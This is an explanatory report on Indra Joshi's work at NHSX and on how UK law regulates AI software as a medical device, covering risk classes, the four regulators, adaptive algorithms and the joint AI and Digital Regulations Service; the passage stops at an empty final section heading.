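# Indra Joshi on regulating AI as a medical device in UK healthcare

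## Who Indra Joshi is and how UK law treats medical AI

Indra Joshi is a British doctor who was Director of AI at NHSX from July 2019 to March 2022. NHSX led digital policy for the NHS in England from 2019 until NHS England absorbed it. Joshi set up the NHS AI Lab there, a national programme that funded the development, testing and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) for health and care. The Lab also funded an advice service that four public bodies built together. Joshi edited a 2019 report on AI policy that covered the rules for medical software. If those rules were inadequate, regulators could coordinate their work better, or ministers and Parliament could change the law. Which was more urgent depends a good deal on what the law already required and who was responsible for checking compliance.

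Joshi came to policy from emergency medicine. In *Dr Indra Joshi*, a European Medical Journal interview from her time at NHSX, she said that a busy emergency department had taught her who the health system's different users were, and that understanding its acronyms had also helped. Before the Lab existed, she was clinical lead for Empower the Person, NHS England's portfolio of digital services for the public. Her biography on NHS England's *Posts by Dr Indra Joshi* lists evidence, digital health standards and AI policy among her concerns in that job.

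Matt Hancock, then health secretary, launched the Lab in August 2019 with a promise of £250 million. Its aims included earlier cancer detection, new dementia treatments and more personalised care. That October, officials gave a broader purpose in a government blog post, *The NHS Artificial Intelligence Lab* (2019), saying they hoped health and care providers would benefit from the best data-driven technology. Most of the money went to the AI in Health and Care Award, a competition for start-ups and NHS research teams. NHS England's *Planning and implementing real world AI evaluations* describes the award's four phases, which ran from design and feasibility testing to deployment and evaluation at several sites.

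The £250 million most often mentioned alongside Joshi's name is what the government promised. By May 2024 the Department of Health and Social Care had cut the Lab's total budget to £139 million, according to Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m* (2024). Of that, £113 million went to 83 projects under the award. That left about £26 million for everything else, including an ethics initiative, a national database of Covid-19 chest images and the regulation programme. A later evaluation led by the University of Edinburgh used a total of £143.5 million. The same figure appears in *Independently evaluating the impact of the NHS AI Lab*, an account by Arden & GEM, the NHS support unit that assisted the evaluators. Computer Weekly described the £143.5 million as the initial outlay, which is hard to reconcile with the 2019 announcement. The difference between £139 million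 and £143.5 million may reflect which years and costs each total includes.

Joshi left NHSX on 31 March 2022 and soon joined Palantir Technologies, a US data analytics company that was then competing for an NHS data platform contract worth an estimated £240 million. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy, told Lovell in *Former NHSX director of AI Indra Joshi joins Palantir Technologies* that the "revolving door" between the NHS and Palantir was very worrying. IT Pro's *Palantir's poaching of former NHSX AI chief branded “scandalous”* reproduced a post in which Barry Mulholland, a former NHS manager, called the hire scandalous and alleged a clear conflict of interest. Palantir welcomed Joshi, pointed to her experience with standards in data and AI governance, and said she would work with its many customers. The NHS said its contracts bar former staff from lobbying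 for a new employer for six months. The dispute concerned the data contract, which Palantir later won, not the regulation of medical devices.

Digital Health News' *Justin Whatling to join Optum UK as chief executive* (2025) reported that she moved again in March 2025, to Optum UK (formerly Emis), which supplies software to GP practices and pharmacies. By that December she was its chief development officer, according to Digital Health News' *First stages announced for Digital Health Rewired 2026* (2025). The US private equity firm TPG has since bought the company. Joshi has worked for companies that sell to the NHS since 2022, which is relevant when comparing her later remarks with those she made in office.

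### When software becomes a medical device

The law governing medical AI in Great Britain is older than nearly all of the products it covers. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 put three European directives, the earliest from 1990, into UK law. The EU replaced those directives with two regulations in 2017, but these took effect in 2021 and 2022, after the UK's post-Brexit transition had ended. They therefore never became law in England, Scotland or Wales, as the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explains in *Regulating medical devices in the UK*. So a developer in Leeds whose neural network reads mammograms must still look up its risk class in an annex to a 1993 directive.

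Under the 2002 Regulations, an instrument, appliance, material or piece of software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for use on human beings for a medical purpose. The MHRA's *Determining if a technology is a medical device* (2023) lists those purposes, which include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease, dealing with injury or handicap, investigating or modifying the anatomy or a physiological process, and controlling conception. A product that works mainly in the way a drug does is not a medical device.

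Whether device law applies to a product depends on its intended purpose, which is the use its maker states for it, rather than on its code. Suppose a company has a program that sorts photographs of skin by the moles in them. If the company sells it to a medical illustrator for tidying an archive, it is ordinary software. If the company offers the same program to patients as a way to find out whether a mole might be cancerous, it becomes AI as a medical device, and the company takes on all the duties of a device manufacturer.

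A maker cannot avoid those duties just by describing its software modestly. The MHRA's guidance *Appendix 1 symptom checkers* treats software as allowing direct diagnosis if it provides a diagnosis by itself, if it provides decisive information for a diagnosis, or if someone claims that it can perform or support a clinician's diagnostic work. If the users are lay people, even an indicative diagnosis may be enough. Software that allows direct diagnosis falls into class IIa, the second of the four risk classes, where the maker's own declaration of compliance is no longer enough.

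### Who checks the product

Of the four classes, the MHRA describes class I as generally low risk, classes IIa and IIb as medium risk, and class III as high risk. The maker works out a device's class by applying the classification rules to its intended purpose. Misclassifying it may lead to enforcement action that delays or stops the sale.

For a software company, the most important distinction is between class I and class IIa. The maker of a class I product declares that it complies, puts the UKCA mark (the British conformity mark) on it and registers it with the MHRA. Nobody outside the company has to examine the product first, unless it is sterile or has a measuring function. For class IIa and above, the maker needs a certificate from an approved body, an independent organisation that the MHRA designates and monitors.

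The government's guidance *Medical devices* sets out how much an approved body examines. The maker of a class IIa device can choose one of four routes: tests on each product or batch, an audit of production quality, an audit of final inspection, or an audit of the whole quality system. A class IIb device needs either the whole-system audit or an examination of the product type together with one of the other three checks. For class III, the whole-system audit also includes the design dossier. The MHRA supervises the approved bodies, keeps the register and polices the market, but it does not ordinarily assess devices in any of these classes before they are sold.

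In *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024), the MHRA acknowledged that many AI products are in the lowest class and can go on sale on the maker's declaration alone, with no independent assessment. It planned to move many of them to a higher class. This contrasts with the strict line on symptom checkers. Presumably the makers of much of this software say that it only flags, ranks or calculates, and leaves the conclusion to a clinician. If so, its classification depends heavily on the maker's wording. The lack of independent assessment also matters for the choice between better coordination and new law, because even if the four regulators agreed completely, they could not demand an outside check that the Regulations do not require.

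Makers still have duties after they sell a device, which the MHRA calls post-market surveillance. Stronger rules on this came into force in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. According to the agency's *Non-technical summary* (2025), makers must have a plan for monitoring their devices, report and investigate serious problems, correct them, tell customers and review safety regularly. For a self-certified product, this may be the first time anyone outside the company closely examines how it performs, and by then clinicians or patients are already using it.

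The MHRA published a draft of further changes in May 2026. In *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*, Latham & Watkins expected the changes to take effect in June 2027 if Parliament agrees.

### Great Britain and Northern Ireland

The rules described so far apply in England, Scotland and Wales. In Northern Ireland, the EU's newer device regulation has applied since May 2021. Products there need the European CE mark, and the UKCA mark alone is not enough. If the EU rules require an outside assessment, a notified body (the EU's equivalent of an approved body) carries it out. A manufacturer may use a UK-based notified body for the Northern Ireland market, but must then also add the UKNI mark and cannot sell goods with that marking in the EU.

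The two regimes can also classify the same product differently. The EU regulation moved some class I devices into higher classes that require assessment by a notified body. A company might therefore certify its own software for sale in Liverpool but need an outside assessor before selling it in Belfast.

Selling in the other direction is easier, since Great Britain accepts CE-marked devices. Under current rules, that acceptance ends in 2028 or 2030, depending on the device and the EU law it meets. On 21 October 2026 the government announced that it would recognise the CE mark indefinitely for devices that comply with current EU regulations. Ross Law (2026), in *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition*, judged that this effectively shelved the plan to make such devices obtain a separate UK mark by 2030. The change still needs legislation and a vote in Parliament, as EconoTimes'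 *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026) pointed out. It would affect around 90% of devices on the market, according to InnoScot Health's *Indefinite recognition of CE-marked devices*. A developer with a European certificate can therefore supply British hospitals without further British review before sale, though the product must still be on the MHRA's register.

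### What the four bodies decide

A conformity mark determines whether a company may sell its product. Three other bodies deal with separate questions: the Health Research Authority (HRA) with whether researchers may test the product on patients, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) with whether the NHS should pay for it, and the Care Quality Commission (CQC) with whether a particular hospital uses it safely. All four bodies describe their roles on their joint advice website, in the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Using this service*.

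| Body | What it decides | When in a product's life |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | Whether health research, such as a study of a new tool on patients' scans, may go ahead | Before a study starts, usually during development |
| MHRA | Which organisations may certify devices, and whether to act against a device that is unsafe or breaks the rules | From clinical investigation through sale to the end of use |
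| NICE | Whether a technology is effective and worth its cost to the NHS | Once there is evidence to judge, before wide adoption |
| CQC | Whether a provider of care in England may register, and whether its services are safe and of good quality | Once a hospital, surgery or care home is using the product |

A company with a program that checks chest X-rays for lung cancer may need research approval to test it on patients' images, then a certificate from an approved body, then a favourable view from NICE if it wants the program adopted nationally. The hospital that buys the program then answers to the CQC for the care it provides with it. Data protection law applies throughout. Each body assesses something different (a study, a product, a purchase or a service), and a favourable decision by one does not bind the next. Some of the tools hospitals buy never involve the MHRA. For example, a system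 that only sends appointment letters has no medical purpose, so device law does not cover it, although the CQC may still look into a hospital whose letters do not reach patients.

### Fixed and adaptive algorithms

Certification is simplest when the product doesn't change afterwards. A fixed algorithm stays as it was when approved until its maker issues a new version. For example, a company might train a program on a million X-rays to spot wrist fractures and then freeze it. The program will give the same answer for the same image in January and in June, so an assessor who tested it in January has tested the version the hospital is using in June.

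An adaptive algorithm keeps changing as it receives new data. For example, a warning system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, might adjust itself every night to the outcomes of the hospital's own patients. The same temperature and blood pressure could then set off the alarm in January but not in June. That change may well be an improvement, if the system had been raising too many false alarms, or it may be a fault that nobody has noticed. Two hospitals that bought the same product could be running different versions a year later.

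The MHRA already tells manufacturers that a change in a product's function, intended use or setting can alter its risk class, and that they should reassess the class regularly. This advice works much better for products updated twice a year than for software that changes itself overnight. The agency and its American and Canadian counterparts have also published principles for predetermined change control plans, which make it possible to trace how a model changes and hold its manufacturer accountable for the effects.

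## What Joshi said was wrong with the rules

In a February 2021 interview with the European Medical Journal, Joshi said that innovation in healthcare AI was outpacing regulation and policy, so useful clinical tools could be delayed in reaching patients. She said developers needed "a clear path" to market and then into hospitals and other care settings, which required joined-up systems. She was also concerned about trust, and thought clear guidance would help people understand the benefits and risks of these technologies.

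Regulation can fall behind because the law has no suitable rule for a new kind of product, or because regulators apply an existing rule slowly and explain it badly. Joshi did not say which she meant, but the remedies she named were administrative, and she did not ask for legislation. The NHS AI Lab would work alongside the regulators, and the AI in Health and Care Award would help guide innovators through the process.

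### The argument for a clear path

Delay harms patients when a product works, and Joshi had examples of products that did. In an article for the website Business and Industry, Joshi wrote that Liverpool Heart and Chest Hospital had cut its wait for an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, from six weeks to nothing after introducing a device that patients wear at home. AI helps technicians to analyse the readings. If the maker of such a device lost a year because it approached the wrong body first, or collected evidence that satisfied one body but not the next, patients would wait longer with no gain in safety. Better directions would save that time without removing any checks. Joshi wanted the checks, and in the same article called for rigorous testing and robust evaluation.

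She described the remedy in *AI-Powered Healthcare*, a podcast interview that the health technology company Healthy.io recorded during the pandemic. She said British regulators were working hard on a "joined-up frontend service" that would guide innovators from a first idea to large-scale use. When the interviewer asked about the challenges for AI in remote care, however, Joshi said companies struggled to show that a product would stay safe and cost-effective in a larger population, to validate their models on the people the product was meant for, and to win trust. A service that tells a company whom to approach would help only indirectly with these problems, and the company would still need to know what counts as a valid test of its model.

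Joshi also had concerns beyond regulation. In mid-2019 she told the Health Foundation (2019), a charity, that NHSX had to help create standards and frameworks and align existing standards. Most of her examples concerned data, such as how computer systems exchange information and how hospitals write discharge summaries. She also warned that much of the NHS lacked the hardware to run automated tools. Her slides for a talk on the Lab, *Accelerating the safe adoption of AI in health and care*, list an "AI Regulation Ecosystem" as one of several programmes.

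The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Navigating the complex world of regulation* made a similar complaint about confusing rules even after the regulators had opened their joint advice website, describing many innovators as facing a "maze of fragmented guidance". Joshi appears to have said nothing in public about device regulation since she left NHSX in March 2022. Her known views therefore date from when she was an official who knew the problem well but also had reason to believe in coordination as the solution, because her own programme was paying for it.

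### The Code of Conduct

*Artificial Intelligence: How to get it right*, which NHSX published on 30 October 2019, is the fullest account of the problem from Joshi's time in government. NHSX said it hoped the report would make clear where the health system could use AI and what policy work this would require. Joshi edited the report with her colleague Jessica Morley, but dozens of people wrote the chapters, so an argument in it is not necessarily Joshi's.

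Joshi and Morley, the two editors, wrote the section on the Code of Conduct for Data-Driven Health and Care Technology, a list of ten principles that dates from September 2018. Most of the principles restated duties from data protection law or NHS guidance. The three new ones required developers to explain their algorithms, produce evidence of effectiveness and define a commercial strategy. The editors presented the Code as an answer to the need for more agile regulation, because the pace of innovation was "always going to be quicker" than regulators' ability to keep up. If they are right, rewriting the law cannot close the gap for long, which makes a code that officials can revise within months attractive.

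The executive summary separates ethical questions about what developers "should" do from regulatory questions about what they "could" do. Morley and five co-authors, who did not include Joshi, explained why in a separate section. Regulation sets out what the law permits, but in healthcare someone also has to ask whether what is permitted is right. For example, a hospital might lawfully use software to predict which patients will miss their appointments. Device law does not settle the ethical question of whether the hospital should then double-book those patients, who may be poorer or more ill than the rest.

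The Code was guidance, and developers could overlook it. In a 2019 NHSX survey, almost a third of developers said they were not following it or were not sure whether they were, mainly because they had not known it existed. NHSX planned to state in funding applications that developers were expected to comply. It was also working with University College London on an online workbook in which developers would answer questions about each principle. Both measures would work best on companies that wanted NHS money or were already trying to comply.

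### Explaining an algorithm and proving that it works

Joshi also co-wrote the section on Principle 7 with Olly Buston, Matthew Fenech, Nika Strukelj, Areeq Chowdhury and Morley. It covers what the report calls algorithmic explainability. NHSX had worked with the think tank Future Advocacy on a guide to what developers should do. Developers would first identify everyone the product affects, then report the type of algorithm, how they had trained it and how they had chosen the data. Next they would submit it for external validation and tell NHSX early how they planned to keep auditing it.

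According to the guide, developers should also map in advance how a tool will affect other services. A tool for patients with diabetes, for example, may change the workload of heart and kidney clinics, because the same patients attend them. Developers should explain to clinicians and patients how far a decision is automated, in words that patient groups have helped to choose, and should record how they decided that the use was acceptable. For validation, they should test their products against standardised datasets "as and when these become available", but companies often had no means of taking such an independent test.

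Mark Salmon, Bernice Dillon, Joshi, Felix Greaves and Neelam Patel wrote about Principle 8, which covers effectiveness and value for money. NHSX had worked with NICE, Public Health England and MedCity, an organisation for life sciences companies in the south-east, on the Evidence Standards Framework for Digital Health Technologies, which NICE published in March 2019. The framework sorts products by what they do and the risk involved. A product that diagnoses patients needs far more evidence than one that only gives them information. Joshi and her co-authors accepted that randomised controlled trials, the usual source of such evidence in medicine, are not always practical for software. NICE was about to pilot the evaluation of some higher-risk products, including one that helps clinicians decide whom to assess for dementia and another that detects irregular heartbeats.

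The framework covered AI only if the algorithm was fixed. The authors wrote that separate standards would apply to adaptive algorithms, but named only Principle 7. So a company with a fixed algorithm for detecting irregular heartbeats could look up the evidence that NICE expected, while a competitor whose algorithm kept learning had only a guide to explaining what it was doing. Several public bodies had worked together successfully on a common document and still had no evidence standard for adaptive products, so the gap is hard to attribute to poor coordination.

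### Five problems along the route

The report's argument for coordination comes from a chapter by Eleonora Harwich and Claudia Martinez of the think tank Reform (unrelated to the political party). They wrote that there were "few issues with the regulation itself" and that the problems were a lack of coordination between regulators and other statutory bodies, and the absence of anything to guide companies through the process. They based this on a literature review, 40 semi-structured interviews and three workshops with 31 participants in total. They counted five regulators involved in the process (the CQC, the HRA, the MHRA, the Information Commissioner's Office and the General Medical Council) and four other statutory bodies, including NICE.

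They grouped the difficulties under five headings:

1. No single body was responsible for the whole process, which made it hard to ensure that regulators coordinated.
2. People on the ground often misread the rules, especially those on data.
3. In a few specific cases the regulation was unfit for its purpose. Following its letter would have been so cumbersome that regulators followed its spirit instead.
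4. Some regulators' remits were unclear or overlapped, so that nobody policed certain requirements.
5. Regulators were uncertain how to deal with some aspects of AI.

Much of the confusion arose before developers had to deal with device law. Those who wanted patient data did not know which legal basis applied, or whether their project counted as research. Harwich and Martinez wrote that using medical data to develop software is always a secondary use, even if doctors will later use the product to treat the same patients, and that the project should have the HRA's approval as research. Although this rule is clear, a hospital data officer and a start-up could disagree about it for months. By contrast, the researchers found the MHRA's guidance on certification clear and this stage "relatively straightforward".

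This supports Joshi's request for a clear path. According to Reform's *Data-driven Healthcare* (2019), the project aimed to make the rules easier to follow, and it produced animated videos, a map of the process and a presentation with links to official guidance. The CQC, the HRA, the MHRA and the Information Commissioner's Office all contributed. However, the method was better at finding where people got lost than at finding missing checks, because people describing their journey through a system are less likely to notice a check that no one has ever required of them.

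### The gaps in detail

Harwich and Martinez recorded that no regulator directly oversaw the quality of the data companies used to train algorithms, so nobody was responsible for preventing bias. For example, a skin cancer program trained almost entirely on photographs of pale skin may do well in the company's own tests and then miss cancers in patients with darker skin.

There were also no standards for validating an algorithm, which means checking that it performs as claimed on data that wasn't used to develop it. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national data systems, was working on this with the MHRA. The rules for adaptive algorithms were also unclear.

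Less than a year later, the same two researchers described these gaps more bluntly in *Realising Smart Regulation in Healthcare* (Harwich and Martinez, 2020). The paper summarised an online event in July 2020 at which Reform and Imperial College London brought together regulators, NHS leaders, academics and innovators. The European directives that then governed devices had no harmonised standard for validating AI, meaning an agreed technical standard that a maker can follow to show compliance with the law. Regulators had "not yet found a way" to assess whether certain algorithms complied, particularly those that used machine learning. Participants suggested that the MHRA look at American work on algorithms that keep learning, although that work did not always fit the European certification rules.

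They also raised a problem that had received little attention in 2019. Regulators had no consolidated register of certified devices, so they could not keep track of products or inspect them at random. The notified bodies that issued the certificates kept the details confidential, so regulators did not have the information to share, even if they were willing. In September 2019 the MHRA published guidance that the two researchers considered a solution.

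Harwich and Martinez still listed the lack of coordination as a separate problem. No system helped regulators work together, and no regulator or company could follow a product through the whole process. By then, NHSX's *Regulating AI in health and care* (2020) had reported on a meeting of the regulators' leaders that Joshi attended.

### What developers and other governments reported

NHSX surveyed developers for four weeks in May and June 2019, and the results give some idea of how companies dealt with these rules. Morley, Marie-Anne Demestihas, Sile Hertz, Ian Newington and Mike Trenell presented the findings in Joshi and Morley's report. Only about half of the developers had sought ethical approval at the start of their work. Half did not intend to seek the CE mark, which medical devices in the UK then needed. The reason they gave most often was that the medical device category did not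 apply to them.

Some of them were surely right, since device law does not cover purely administrative software. But just under half of the products were for diagnosis, and others were for self-care and monitoring, which can also be medical purposes. The chapter suggests a general misunderstanding, as it was often unclear whether an algorithm counted as a device. Better guidance would help companies that misread the definition more than those whose products are hard to classify because the law is badly drawn, and the survey cannot show how many companies were in each position.

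The same chapter gives reason for caution about the bottleneck Joshi feared. Only a third of the UK developers expected their product to be ready for use at scale within a year. Worldwide, just under half of the available products had permission to go on sale. Many tools, then, were late because their makers had not finished them. Asheem Singh and Charlotte Holloway of the RSA, a London charity that researches social policy, interviewed 12 people who developed, bought or used such technology. They concluded that clinical adoption depended mainly on patient acceptance, evidence and clinicians willing to champion a product. Regulation may well have delayed good products, but neither the survey nor the interviews measured by how much.

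Joshi co-wrote the chapter on other countries with Clara Lubbers, Meredith Makeham and Rodney Ecclestone. They had surveyed members of the Global Digital Health Partnership, a group of governments and health agencies. Over 81% said that the body responsible for digital health did not regulate adaptive algorithms in clinical use. The chapter does not give the number of replies, but most of its percentages would fit sixteen, which would mean thirteen members gave this answer. Only 44% had a national or regional policy framework for AI in health, although 62% of the AI products members cited were already in use.

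The survey drew few replies, but its result is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on coordination. Other countries divide the work among regulators differently from England, so if most of them had the same gap, a likelier cause is something they share, such as device laws that assume a product will not change after approval. However, the survey covered what regulators did, not what the law allowed them to do. Some may have had the power to act but lacked the staff or confidence to use it. Three-quarters of members said their regulators were looking to change their remit, which suggests many thought their existing powers were inadequate.

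Governments have moved slowly since. *Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region* (Adib, Letchford and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10 of 50 countries surveyed in the World Health Organization's European Region in 2024 and 2025 had developed new laws specifically on AI in health, and four had a health-specific AI strategy. The countries and questions differ from those of 2019, so the figures do not show a trend.

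### Poor coordination or missing rules

Several of the problems do fit the diagnosis of poor coordination. Companies approach public bodies in the wrong order, hospitals misread data law, and regulators each assume another is responsible. They all need a shared account of who does what, which regulators can supply without waiting for Parliament.

Agreement among regulators could close only part of the gap over training data. They could agree that one of them should take charge of it, which would be real progress. But that regulator would also need a requirement to enforce and a right to see the data, and agreement alone could not create either.

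The missing validation standard is a different kind of fault, because explaining the process more clearly would not have given companies a standard to follow. Writing one takes technical work, such as deciding what data an algorithm should be tested on and how many errors are acceptable for a given use. The MHRA and NHS Digital could do much of that together. *Regulation and standards*, from the NHS training body Health Education England, later described a related weakness. Compliance with device law centred on records of design decisions and testing, more than on clinical or technical evidence of performance. Many of the people interviewed thought AI might need its own rules.

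Adaptive algorithms are the clearest case of a fault in the rules. *Governing Data and Artificial Intelligence for Health Care* (Morley, Murphy and colleagues, 2022), which Joshi co-authored, described existing approaches as "not optimal" for such products because most changes in performance meant evaluating the whole model again. The paper appeared in January 2022, two months before she left NHSX. Under that rule, a sepsis alarm that adjusts itself every night would need a new evaluation every day. Even if five regulators agreed perfectly, they would have to take on an impossible workload or ignore the rule. The United States and Japan were already considering ways to approve planned changes in advance.

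The paper, which Joshi wrote with four colleagues, draws on interviews with policymakers from ten countries and territories and a focus group of six people. The participants wanted few new regulations, and only where the special features of AI made device law unfit. Adaptive algorithms meet that test. The participants also attributed the gaps partly to regulators' lack of staff with the skills to close them, a shortage that neither coordination nor legislation would fix. Joshi and her colleagues chose their interviewees largely by availability and called the work a starting point. Even so, as a co-author, Joshi accepted that the existing rules did not work well for at least one kind of product.

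Harwich and Martinez may therefore have been right, at least by count, that the law had few faults. Most of the companies they studied probably lost more time to confusion over data than to the lack of a rule for algorithms that change. But the faults they found in the rules concerned how a regulator can tell whether an AI product works, whether it works for every group of patients, and whether it still works after it has changed. A company that understood the process perfectly would have reached those questions sooner, but would still have found no settled answer.

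## The joint advice service of four regulators

On 28 January 2020, Matthew Gould, the chief executive of NHSX, called together the heads of the public bodies that shared responsibility for AI in health and care. Twenty people attended, including the chief executives of the MHRA, the CQC and the HRA, the deputy chief executive of NICE and the Information Commissioner. Joshi was one of five people from NHSX. Gould described the three-hour meeting in a post on a UK government blog. Joshi's name appears only in the attendance list, so the views in the post are Gould's.

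Gould saw more wrong than poor coordination. There were "lots of regulators on the pitch", but there were also gaps in the rules, and nobody had worked out how to regulate systems that constantly change their own algorithms. Unsafe AI might come into use. Gould thought it more likely that clinicians and companies would hold back until they had a regulatory framework to protect them, and that patients would lose out. By Gould's account, the meeting agreed on six needs:

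1. Clear roles, with the MHRA responsible for safety, the HRA for research, NICE for value and the CQC for how care providers use AI.
2. A single platform where innovators could get advice and deal with all the regulators.
3. A joint sandbox, meaning one supervised space for developing and testing AI in place of each regulator's own.
4. Enough capacity to assess AI quickly and in volume, either inside the regulators or in organisations they accredit.
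5. A plan for machine learning, which NHSX would draft as a matter of policy and then hand to the regulators.
6. Communication with clinicians, innovators and the public.

The NHS AI Lab would pay regulators to develop the capability for this work. With money and goodwill, regulators could set up a shared website or a testing scheme, but the plan for machine learning was harder because they first had to decide what the rule should be.

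When the group met again a year later, in January 2021, its officials were pursuing both better coordination and new law. In NHS England's *Working together to improve the AI regulation system* (2021), Gould reported that the MHRA was working on new foundations for regulating AI, and that the Medicines and Medical Devices Act would provide the powers to update device law. NICE and the MHRA were developing methods and standards for data and analytics. The group had also begun to plan a "multi agency advice service", the single platform it had discussed the year before. Gould's update did not mention the joint sandbox, and the MHRA later opened its own, the AI Airlock.

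### From plan to website

NICE ran the advice project with the MHRA, the CQC and the HRA as partners. Carly Wheeler (2021), the HRA's policy manager for data and AI, reported on the first interviews in *What do developers and adopters of AI health technologies want*. The interviewees were ten developers, nine adopters (hospitals, surgeries and care providers that buy or use a technology) and 15 representative organisations such as industry bodies. Many could not tell which steps the law required and which were only advisable. One complained of having to "go from agency to agency" for information.

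Adopters also wanted regulators to appraise products robustly for safety, effectiveness and fairness, which an advice website could not do. Wheeler promised that the four bodies would go beyond advice and align their requirements where possible, so that companies would not have to do the same work twice.

In October 2021 an NHSX panel assessed and passed the design that NICE had developed with BJSS, a technology consultancy. The team had dropped plans for user accounts because the NHS Innovation Service, an existing support platform for companies, already had them. After testing the wording on users, the team had also replaced "must" and "should" with "legal requirement" and "best practice".

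The panel set out its reservations in NHSX's *NICE AI Regulation Service alpha assessment* (2022). It asked whether the team could solve some problems at source, for example by removing outdated or duplicate pages from the regulators' own websites. It also asked how the team would give policymakers evidence that might help simplify the rules, and how anyone would measure long-term aims such as safer products. One of the team's proposed measures was the number of visitors who spent 30 seconds or more on a guidance page, which would show that people were reading the guidance but not that they had followed it.

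The partners put an early version of the developers' pages online in August 2022, according to NHS England's *The multi-agency advisory service (MAAS)*. They opened the developers' section to the public in March 2023 and launched the whole site, as the AI and Digital Regulations Service, that June. The service cost little by the Lab's standards. NICE (2022) advertised one contract, for October 2022 to February 2023, at £350,000 to £374,825. In *Framework Schedule 6A* (2023), NICE committed another £361,665 to BJSS for seven months of improvements after the launch.

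Joshi left NHSX in March 2022, five months before the early version appeared. She had directed the programme that paid for the service, attended the meeting where Gould proposed it and argued for something like it in public. The partners do not credit her with designing it in their published accounts of the work. At the launch, Dominic Cushnan, by then NHS England's director of AI, imaging and deployment, credited the Lab with bringing the regulators together.

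### What developers and adopters get

The website has separate routes for developers and adopters. The developers' route follows a product from first idea through development, sale, use and later updates, and has further sections on data law and cyber security. Each page names the body that wrote it, the parts of the UK it covers, and whether the step is a legal requirement or best practice. This labelling most directly addresses the complaint that Wheeler heard. However, the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *All developers' guidance*, which gathers the pages into one document, is about 180 pages long.

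The adopters' route covers choosing, piloting and rolling out a product. For example, a GP practice that wants software to write up its consultations can follow links in the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Latest news* to the CQC's guidance on AI in general practice, which outlines what inspectors will look at, and to an NHS England register of suppliers. Suppliers certify themselves for the register, so the practice still has to do its own checks.

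NHS staff praised the service at its launch. Haris Shuaib, who runs clinical scientific computing at Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London, called it "an incredible resource" for work that had been challenging and risky. Suraj Menon, a consultant radiologist in Kent, said it gave him confidence that the products he used were safe, effective and good value. Menon's confidence seems misplaced, because the service doesn't test products. Hospitals have to get that assurance from the product's certificate, the published evidence and their own checks.

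The partners have also narrowed what they offer. In NICE's *One-stop-shop for AI and digital regulations for health and social care launched*, they promised "access to specialist support" as well as a website, and NICE said the service could respond to individual enquiries. The AI and Digital Regulations Service now says it does not provide direct advisory support. It explains the rules and directs people elsewhere for answers.

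The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Support for developers* lists where companies can get help. The MHRA helps them work out whether their software is a medical device, and the HRA takes questions about research. NICE Advice helps with evidence and preparing for a NICE evaluation. The Information Commissioner's Office aims to answer most questions about innovation and data protection within 15 days. The NHS Innovation Service offers a free review of a company's needs and matches it with organisations that can help. It refers companies with regulatory questions to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, but also says they can get that service's support through the NHS Innovation Service. A company with a difficult question could therefore be referred back and forth between the two services before reaching an official who can answer it.

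In October 2026, more than three years after its launch, the website still carried a beta label. The partners were keeping its news up to date, and that month they posted the government's response to the National Commission. Some of the guidance, however, was out of date. In August 2026 the page on writing a value proposition, a statement of what a product offers the NHS, still recommended NICE's Office for Market Access, which NICE had merged into NICE Advice. Small errors like this are likely when four organisations describe the same rules and services on both a shared website and their own. Long-term funding also looks uncertain, since the site names the Lab as its funder and the Lab was a five-year programme that began in 2019.

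### A chest X-ray tool, step by step

Suppose a company in Sheffield has written a program with a fixed algorithm that marks possible lung cancers on chest X-rays, so that radiologists can look at the most worrying images first. The company starts by writing down the product's intended purpose, which must cover what the software does, which patients it is for, who will use it and where. "Marks suspected tumours on adults' chest X-rays for hospital radiologists" clearly describes a medical device. The company decides for itself whether its product is a medical device, and can ask the MHRA if it is unsure.

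The company must then work out the program's risk class. NHS Innovation Service's *Regulation* puts software that provides information for a diagnosis in class IIa, but software that informs decisions that might result in serious harm in class IIb. A radiologist who relies on the program and misses a tumour could seriously harm a patient, so the company has to decide which description fits. It can find the rules on the website, and an approved body will check its answer.

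The company needs thousands of X-rays from hospitals to train and test the program. The HRA decides whether the research may go ahead in the NHS after an independent ethics committee has given its opinion. The HRA's Confidentiality Advisory Group advises on any use of confidential patient information. The hospital can still refuse to hand over the images. If the company later wants to try its uncertified program on patients, it may need the MHRA's approval for a clinical investigation.

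The service is probably most useful for the steps a newcomer would not think to look for. AI and Digital Regulations Service lists the rules on medical exposure to ionising radiation among the required steps, and a software company that owns no X-ray machine might never have heard of them. According to the same list, the company will need evidence of a higher standard if it hopes to sell the program for screening healthy people.

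Once the approved body has issued a certificate, the company can apply the UKCA mark, register the program with the MHRA and sell it in Great Britain. NICE decides whether to recommend the program to the NHS and can attach conditions. In May 2025, for instance, it recommended an AI system that detects skin cancer, but only for three years while researchers collected more evidence. The hospital decides whether to buy the program. It will probably ask whether the program meets the NHS's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which cover clinical safety, data protection, security, usability and how well the program works with other systems.

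The CQC then looks at the care the hospital provides, including how it uses the program. The company would not normally have to register with the CQC just for selling software to a hospital. If it also employed radiologists to report on the scans, it might be providing a health service and have to register.

Two years later the company wants the program to detect collapsed lungs too. That changes the intended purpose, so the product needs a new regulatory assessment. The company may also need more images, further research approval and new evidence for NICE.

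The company has now dealt separately with the HRA, an approved body, the MHRA, NICE and at least one hospital. It could have learned about each of them at the start from the AI and Digital Regulations Service, which might have saved it months. But the service could not have approved anything, combined two applications or bound a regulator to the website's summary of the rules. The MHRA warns on its pages of the site that they do not replace formal statutory guidance. The company remains responsible if it misreads a summary and puts its product in the wrong class.

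### Whether the service has worked

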